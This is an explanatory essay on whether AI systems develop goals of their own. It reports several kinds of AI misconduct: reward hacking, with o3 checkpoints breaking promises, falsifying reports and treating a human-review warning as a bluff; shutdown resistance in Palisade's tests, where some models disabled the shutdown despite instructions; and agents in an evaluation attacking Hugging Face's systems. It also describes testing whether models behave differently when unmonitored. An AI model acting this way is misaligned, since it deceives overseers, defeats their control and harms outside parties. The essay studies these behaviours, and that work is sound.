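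Experimenters can settle some of these questions by changing the circumstances, such as by using another kind of cheese or feeding the mouse first. If two descriptions would always predict the same behaviour, safety researchers don't need to tell them apart. But two descriptions of an AI's goals may predict different behaviour only in situations that nobody can safely stage, such as a real opportunity to take over its own servers. Researchers then have to choose between descriptions that fit all the evidence they have.

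Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice competing for the cheese. If one walks away while the other watches, it may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing. To predict either mouse, an observer has to model what each thinks about the other, which quickly becomes too much to calculate. The usual measures avoid this by treating everything except one agent as a passive environment. This simplification is a serious weakness for AI oversight, where an AI and its overseers may each be trying to predict the other. An AI that obeys an order to stop may be willing to stop, or it may have worked out that refusing would get it retrained.

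They also don't expect researchers to find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that this is because networks can implement the same goal in many different ways. That is a good reason to doubt that one detector will work on every network, but the experiment is weak evidence that goals are impossible to find, because it used only raw weights. A network's activity while it works on a task may be easier to interpret.

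Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching systems in realistic simulations and recording features such as persistence, without claiming to have found a goal inside the system. They admit that simulations may not resemble how people use AI. Their argument is strongest against treating a single score as a fact about a machine. It doesn't show that all descriptions are equally good. Dennett, whose view they draw on, held that how well a description predicts is objective.

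### Looking for the goal inside

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues combined tests of behaviour with a search for goals in a network's activity. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published. They gave the model a text map of a maze, and it had to reach a goal square one step at a time. It made 3,000 journeys through 300 mazes of different sizes and densities.

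The model chose worse moves in larger and denser mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so it wasn't relying on a habit such as always heading right.

The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model took the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of those runs, compared with 76% when there was no key.

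This looks a little like a rat pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal didn't fully suppress the association. The model's tendency to go for keys could come from habit or from a slight attachment to them. Putting an obstacle in front of a useless key would help show which, but the study didn't include that test.

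#### Reading the map

Arghal and colleagues used *probes*, small programs trained to work out from a network's activity what information it contains. The model seemed to have a rough map of the maze before it began to reason about its move. At that stage, a probe could identify about 70% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position, even in the largest mazes, but it was poor at recognising walls.

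The researchers then compared the model's moves with the map the probe had decoded. On average, 82.5% of the moves were the best available on that map. Of the moves that were bad in the real maze, 58% would have been right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from a mistaken picture of the maze, not from a lack of goal-directedness. But the real maze predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did, at about 87%, so the probe had missed some of the information the model was using.

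They also looked for plans. A probe could predict the model's next move 66% of the time after the model had reasoned and 42% of the time before, compared with 25% for guessing. The probe was better at predicting sequences of five or more moves before reasoning than after, but even then it got only 7% of five-move sequences entirely right. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from a broad representation of the route towards the next step.

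A probe can find information that a system never uses. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced parts of its activity with activity from a maze where the goal or the model was in a different place. Replacing the activity in one layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, didn't change the model's moves. Replacing it in all the layers at once did change them, but only when the replacement was made in the text describing the maze or just before the model stated its move. The study shows that the network contains information about the goal, but it doesn't establish that the signals the probes detected cause the model to pursue the goal.

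Even clear evidence that a stored goal causes a system's plan would not settle whether the system wants that goal. A route finder also stores its destination, and changing that destination changes the route. To show attachment to a goal, researchers would need to find a representation of it that keeps guiding the system after the user has asked for something else.

### Five tests

Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with goals its developers didn't intend might behave well, or fail a safety test on purpose, whenever that served those goals. The *unmonitored choice* in the table below therefore compares what a system does when it expects someone to check its work with what it does when it expects nobody to. In the table, X is the outcome the system may want.

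| Test | Result | What it would show | What could imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle: block the usual way to X | The system finds another way | It wants X in the behaviourist sense, at least during this task | A neutral planner in a scaffold that keeps asking for X; a memorised response to a familiar obstacle |
| Goal swap: ask for Y instead | It plans equally well for Y | Its planning skill doesn't depend on wanting X | A system that wants X but complies to keep its users' trust; an attachment too weak to affect this choice |
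| Goal swap: ask for Y instead | It keeps serving X | It is attached to X | A misunderstood request; a habit; less skill at Y |
| Devaluation: make X worthless | It stops pursuing X | It was acting for X's current value, not out of habit | A language model writing what a sensible character would do; a stored record of outcomes with no planning |
| Devaluation: make X worthless | It continues | It has a habit, or is attached to X regardless of the value others place on it | A system that doesn't know the value has changed |
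| Unmonitored choice: let it expect that nobody will check | It turns to X only when it expects no check | It wants X and hides this from observers | Random variation; a change in the wording of the prompt; playing a part that the situation suggests |
| Unmonitored choice: let it expect that nobody will check | It behaves the same either way | Its good behaviour doesn't depend on being watched | A system that has recognised the test |
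| Internal probing: look for X in its activity and alter it | X is present and altering it changes the plan | The system uses a representation of X to choose its actions | A planner storing a goal that its user supplied; an alteration that disrupts the system in other ways |

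## What trained systems have shown

Researchers have run rough versions of most of these tests on trained systems. Few of them were trying to settle the dispute between Soares and his critics, so we have to work out what each side would have expected for each result.

### Training for one outcome and getting another

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the character still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and mostly ignored the coin.

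In the training levels, moving right earned as many points as going after the coin and was apparently easier to learn. Anyone who watched only those levels would have thought the network was after the coin. The network kept its skill in the new levels, so its failure there counts as goal misgeneralisation rather than plain incompetence.

A character running right will often hit a coin by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later version of the experiment with 100,000 training levels, in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

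Langosco and colleagues found similar results in mazes. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner during training still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Another mouse, trained to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It's hard to call this a mistake, because nothing in its training had shown whether colour or shape mattered.

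In a third game, the network earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the network routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned nothing. Collecting keys, an instrumental goal, had started to function like a terminal goal.

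Soares would have predicted these results, since he expects systems to pursue things that merely correlated with the training target. The results don't count against Christiano, who also thinks this can happen. They also don't show how a planner that takes requests would behave, because these networks couldn't be given a new goal.

The mismatch in CoinRun was easy to reduce once the researchers knew about it. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the network far more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make an agent find coins anywhere. The mouse's preference for the corner was harder to reduce, and faded only when the cheese's position had varied over quite a large area. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reproduced the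 problem in similar cheese games, where low-scoring networks were still competent enough to pursue the wrong goal.

Developers can therefore correct a wrong goal if they think of a situation in which it leads to different behaviour than the intended goal would, and include that situation in training. This is simple for a coin, but much harder when the two goals differ only in situations that developers haven't imagined or can't safely create.

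### Pursuing the score

When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, the intended behaviour always comes with a high score from the *grader*, the automated process that scores the model's answers. A model that tries to do what its developers want behaves the same as one that tries to get a high score, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader:

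1. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents about a fictional world in which the grader rewards one kind of behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents that swapped the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

The documents described only what the grader and the leadership preferred, not how AI models behave, so they gave the copies no behaviour to imitate. The researchers used documents rather than stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test and do whatever the testers seemed to want.

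In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its coding work only by breaking the promise. The researchers tested checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3. These checkpoints had received no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

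| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint followed the grader's preference in both cases. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model had an incentive to falsify reports. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. The relative influence of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints weren't just becoming more suggestible.

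Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also shifted their choices more towards the grader's preferences. On one choice of coding style, the average shift was 33 percentage points for an ordinary version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version whose training led it to cheat. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

The late checkpoint behaves like a planner whose goal comes from its beliefs about the grader. It will plan for honesty or deception, whichever it thinks will score well. This is close to what Christiano predicted about reward. It also fits Soares's claim that systems will want something other than what their developers intended, although he expected a complicated mix of goals and the score is a fairly simple one. The result counts most against the hope that a capable model will stay neutral through heavy reinforcement learning,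 which porby had already doubted.

The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made promise-breaking less common, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. The o3 that OpenAI released had also received safety training that these checkpoints had not.

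#### Reward for its own sake?

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a forum post about the same model, describes a simpler test. The prompt told the model what kind of number to output but contained a hint that the opposite kind would earn a reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. It didn't follow the hint when the number was labelled as a cost or a loss. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that a human would review its reasoning if it disobeyed, and in some cases it had decided that the warning was a bluff.

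A system could seek reward for its own sake or to stop training from changing some other goal. The second possibility is more worrying because the system might behave very differently once nobody could retrain it. Højmark and colleagues say their method doesn't distinguish the two.

Participants in the discussion of the toy environment disagreed about which was more likely. One argued that a system with a secret long-term goal would avoid such blatant cheating, since the cheating would give it away. Another replied that the model had not yet been through training that punished it for looking misaligned, and that it might reason, correctly, that cheating in a toy game wouldn't lead to serious retraining. This second participant didn't think the model was capable enough to be pursuing a long-term plan, but concluded from the model's reasoning that "we can't tell what it is".

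Score-seeking also appears in models other than o3. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at the highest detected rate of any public model METR had tested in that setup. Rogero (2026) argues in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that more capable models game their scores in more sophisticated ways. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the parties to the dispute, published his report.

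### Plans inside networks

The AlphaGo network can pick strong moves without looking ahead, but some networks learn to look ahead even though nobody programmed them to. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network from the chess program Leela without its usual search software. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

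Bush, Chung and colleagues found fuller evidence of search in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and a careless push can make it unsolvable. The network formed plans for moving the boxes, apparently by searching forwards and backwards at the same time. It played better when it had extra time to compute. When the researchers edited an internal plan, the network acted on the edited version, so the plan was guiding its moves.

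Editing the Sokoban player's plan didn't change its goal, which was still to get boxes onto the marked squares. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues came closer to changing a goal in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They studied a network controlling a cheese-seeking mouse, like the one Langosco and colleagues had trained, and found eleven parts of it that tracked the position of the cheese. By altering these parts, they could partly steer the mouse to a place with no cheese.

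The mouse used the same ability to get through the maze wherever it was heading, which supports Christiano's view that much of a system's skill can serve different goals. But the researchers could only partly control where the mouse went, and they found that the network had several goals, which depended on the situation. The network fits somewhere between Carlsmith's clean and messy kinds of goal-directedness. Redirecting the mouse also required editing the network's activity, whereas a route finder only needs a new address.

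There is similar evidence for language models over very short distances. Arghal and colleagues list several studies in which models chose a later word before writing the words that led up to it. In one, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chose a rhyming word before it began a line of verse. When they replaced the planned word with another, the model wrote a line that ended naturally in the new word. This was a successful goal swap, although the plan was only one line long.

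Højmark and colleagues describe a result from Anthropic that bears more directly on wanting. Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 represented tasks differently depending on whether they were easy to cheat on, and that this difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training score fell. This intervention shows that the representation influenced what the model did, which a probe alone could not show.

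### Whether wanting has grown with task length

If Soares is right, systems that finish longer tasks should also want more. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and a model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, over 270 times GPT-4's.

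METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and a correction in March 2026 lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. How fast horizons are growing is also uncertain. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites METR's earlier estimate that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

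On Soares's definition, these figures imply some increase in wanting. His critics accept that, but the horizons alone can't show whether the models keep goals nobody asked them to pursue.

#### Keeping to an assigned goal

*Technical Report* (2025), a study of language-model agents, measured *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions. All the agents drifted more in long tasks that required them to adapt and pressured them to change goals. The amount of drift varied widely with capability. The agents seemed to drift partly because they increasingly copied patterns from earlier in the text as it grew longer.

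Agents had become better at keeping to a goal by the time of *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). In one simulation, agents had to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits by trading shares. Recent models kept to this goal even under pressure to drop it. But when researchers started them off with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted too.

An agent firmly attached to profits should have corrected the course it inherited. These agents seem to have taken their goal partly from whatever the text suggested someone was trying to do, as porby's account of neutral predictors would lead us to expect. But their greater resistance to pressure is the kind of change Soares predicted would come with longer tasks. The study also notes that agents' tendency to lose track of their goals currently limits how well they could carry out a long deception, so greater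 steadiness has a drawback.

Many models still fail at long tasks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), researchers lengthened a set of simulated physical tasks in stages. A GPT-5 model's success rate fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and then 7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 did about as badly. Neither was among the strongest models by then, so the figures are more useful for illustrating how failures accumulate than for judging how long a task the best models can now complete.

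#### Random errors or consistent ones

When a model fails at a long task, it may fail in the same way each time, as if it were aiming at the wrong thing, or in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 12 has a squared error of 4, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but all from variance, so its incoherence is 1.

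The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among repeated attempts at the same question, the longer ones were less consistent, though about as accurate. When researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently in nearly every sample.

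Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their ability to identify the target improved faster than their ability to keep moving towards it. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

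Critics replied that the measure can't support this conclusion. Incoherence is variance's share of the total error, so it can rise while a system becomes much better at reaching its target. If a model's squared bias falls from 4 to 0.1 and its variance from 4 to 0.9, its total error falls from 8 to 1, but its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM pointed out that a model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would count as highly incoherent, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent. A second post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argued that the experiments don't determine the conclusion.

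Another limitation is that the study examines failures, while Soares's claim is about systems that succeed. A system might pursue its goal steadily on every task it can manage and still fail randomly on the ones it can't. The results do count against the idea that more reasoning or a larger model automatically produces single-minded behaviour. They are weaker evidence about hidden goals, because the researchers measured how far answers were from the right one, and a system can give right answers for many reasons.

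#### Mentioning the goal in a game of Risk

Another rough sign of goal-directedness is how often a model refers to its goal while planning. Ekne (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents*, had four models play the board game Risk against one another. Each had 90 seconds to plan each turn and had to control 65% of the territories to win. After 32 games, Ekne searched the written plans from 946 turns for explicit references to this goal.

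In a second tournament, the same cheap model carried out every player's plans, which left planning as the only difference between them.

| Model | Wins in the first tournament | Plans that mentioned the goal | Wins when only planning differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 58.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.1 (GPT-5.5 in the second tournament) | 6 | 0.4% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3.1% | 10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2 | 1.4% | 6 |

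Gemini's plans mentioned the goal more often as it got closer to winning, from 40% of plans when it held fewer than ten territories to all of them when it held twenty or more. Across all the models, players gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when their plans mentioned the goal and 4.1 when they didn't. Ekne notes that this doesn't prove mentioning the goal helped. Gemini produced most of the plans that mentioned the goal and was also the strongest player, which could explain the difference.

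The link between restating a goal and planning well looks even weaker in the second tournament, where the gaps between planners were small enough to be chance. A model can evidently plan about as well without restating its goal. Neither result shows that a model wanted its goal, because the goal came from the prompt and stayed the same throughout each game. A better test of wanting would change the winning condition halfway through a game and see which models kept collecting territory.

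#### A forecast that came due

In the discussion under Soares's 2023 post, the alignment researcher Alex Turner gave a 70% chance that, by 1 December 2025, AI would be able to write novels that beat a random novel from a typical American bookstore at least half the time. The judges could be people who didn't know which was which, or language models that usually agreed with people. If that happened, he was 85% confident that an AI about as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. Together, these forecasts imply a chance of about 60% that AI would manage a long creative task without becoming much more of an agent.

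No published test seems to have met these conditions by the deadline, so neither the first forecast nor the second, which depends on it, has a clear result. Even a convincing set of novels might not have settled the second, because another participant objected that deciding what counts as tool-like was almost the whole disagreement. Turner thought a bet only needed people to judge it, and suggested polling AI researchers about how much a system seemed to want things.

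He also expected most real-world agency to come from scaffolds that prompt a model to plan, criticise its plan, act and review the result. Scaffolds are still important, but the checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues studied suggest that reinforcement learning can give a model tendencies that no scaffold prompted.

### Being stopped

Soares's most worrying prediction is that a capable system will treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, have tested this since 2025. Their paper *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026) covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Each model worked through simple problems on a computer and learned partway through that the computer would shut down before the model had finished.

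Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism and kept working, while others rarely or never did. Interference rates reached 97% even when models were explicitly told not to interfere. The wording and position of the instruction also mattered. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than in the user's message.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a more ordinary explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's test and found that it treated finishing the problems as the main job. When they added a clear instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini stopped interfering with the shutdown, and so did o3 and o4-mini.

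These three models behaved more like the robot planner with the switch on its map than like a system that cared about its own survival, which would have had little reason to give way just because the instructions were clearer. At first, being shut down counted as failing the task, so the models avoided it. Once the instructions made allowing shutdown part of the task, they no longer had a reason to avoid it. Christiano would expect this behavior from a system whose goals come from its prompt.

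But Soares's argument is about finishing tasks, not fearing death, and some models did bypass the shutdown to finish a few easy problems. Ambiguity is also a less convincing explanation for models that resisted after being explicitly instructed not to, especially when the instruction was placed where it should have had the most authority. If training had mainly rewarded finishing tasks, those models might have learned to prioritize finishing them.

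Palisade's tests were short, and the models had little to gain by continuing. The tests show that a model can follow an instruction to finish a task instead of an instruction to stop, and that developers can often fix this by telling the model which instruction matters more. A system with a long-term goal of its own might obey in such a test and resist only when it had a real chance of success.

### The incident of July 2026

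In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a computer-security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Soares can point out that systems trained to get past obstacles treated the evaluation's limits as obstacles too. Christiano's prediction fits at least as well, because the agents were interested in what determined their score. Greenblatt could reply that the evaluation gave the agents the goal of doing well, so a planner with no lasting goals might have done the same if its scaffold kept prompting it for a better result. Yudkowsky could say that a wide enough search for a high score was always likely to find a route through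 someone else's computers, whatever the agents wanted.

These explanations predict different behaviour if the conditions change. Agents that cared only about the score should lose interest in the scorer once they learned that nobody would use its results. Agents following the task in their prompt should switch to a new task when given one. If they kept investigating the scorer in both cases, that would be much stronger evidence of a goal of their own, but the behaviour might still be a habit left over from training. The incident happened under only one set of conditions, so it doesn't show how the agents would have behaved in these cases.
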